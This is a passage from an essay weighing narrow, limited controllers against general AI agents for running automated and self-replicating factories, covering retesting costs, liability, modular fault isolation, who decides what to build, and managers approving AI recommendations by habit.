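Manufacturers also value predictability. A company that makes aircraft parts must show that its process reliably meets specifications, and may have to retest it after a significant change. Suppose an agent finds a furnace setting that saves $1,000 a day, but testing the new process costs $200,000. The change must stay in place for 200 days to pay for itself, so an agent that found a slightly better setting every week would mostly create expenses. A narrow controller that stays within the approved limits avoids the expense of retesting.

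Liability gives companies another reason to prefer separate, limited systems. If a part fails, investigators need to find out which step went wrong and who approved it. This is easier when different systems handle inspection, scheduling and furnace control. Drexler also mentions that modular design helps isolate faults. A single model running 100,000 factories could make the same mistake in all of them at once. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of such failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to remain.

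### Deciding what to build

A factory can operate without a control system that chooses its purpose or prefers one product to another. Customers can place orders, managers can set targets, and a fixed rule can switch the factory from copying itself to making products once it reaches a certain size. When there are no orders, the factory can stop.

An AI could still help by working out which products are feasible and what they would cost. A reader's comment on Davidson and MacAskill's conversation distinguishes this from finding out what people want. An AI could learn how much material and work a chair takes without asking a carpenter, but it would have more trouble finding out how much someone would give up to own the chair. Drexler makes the related point that design includes identifying what people want, so human oversight can make the result more valuable.

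Even if people keep making the decisions, it matters which people. Binder warns that a government with fully automated industry would no longer depend on its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and could ignore them. Whether the same machines build drones or hospitals is a political choice, and a more intelligent controller would not settle who has the right to make it.

A factory too far away for anyone to consult would come closest to creating a technical need to hand over the decision. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a self-replicating factory there could not wait for instructions after every surprise. It might need considerable freedom to choose what to build next. But people could still set its purpose and limits before launch, for example by telling it to build one telescope and then stop.

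In everyday business, people are more likely to hand decisions to an AI out of habit. If an AI recommends thousands of changes a year to what a group of factories makes, a busy manager might approve them all without reading them, much as drivers follow GPS directions without checking a map. The company could instead have the AI group its recommendations into a few dozen larger choices, each with several alternatives, so the manager has time to consider each one.
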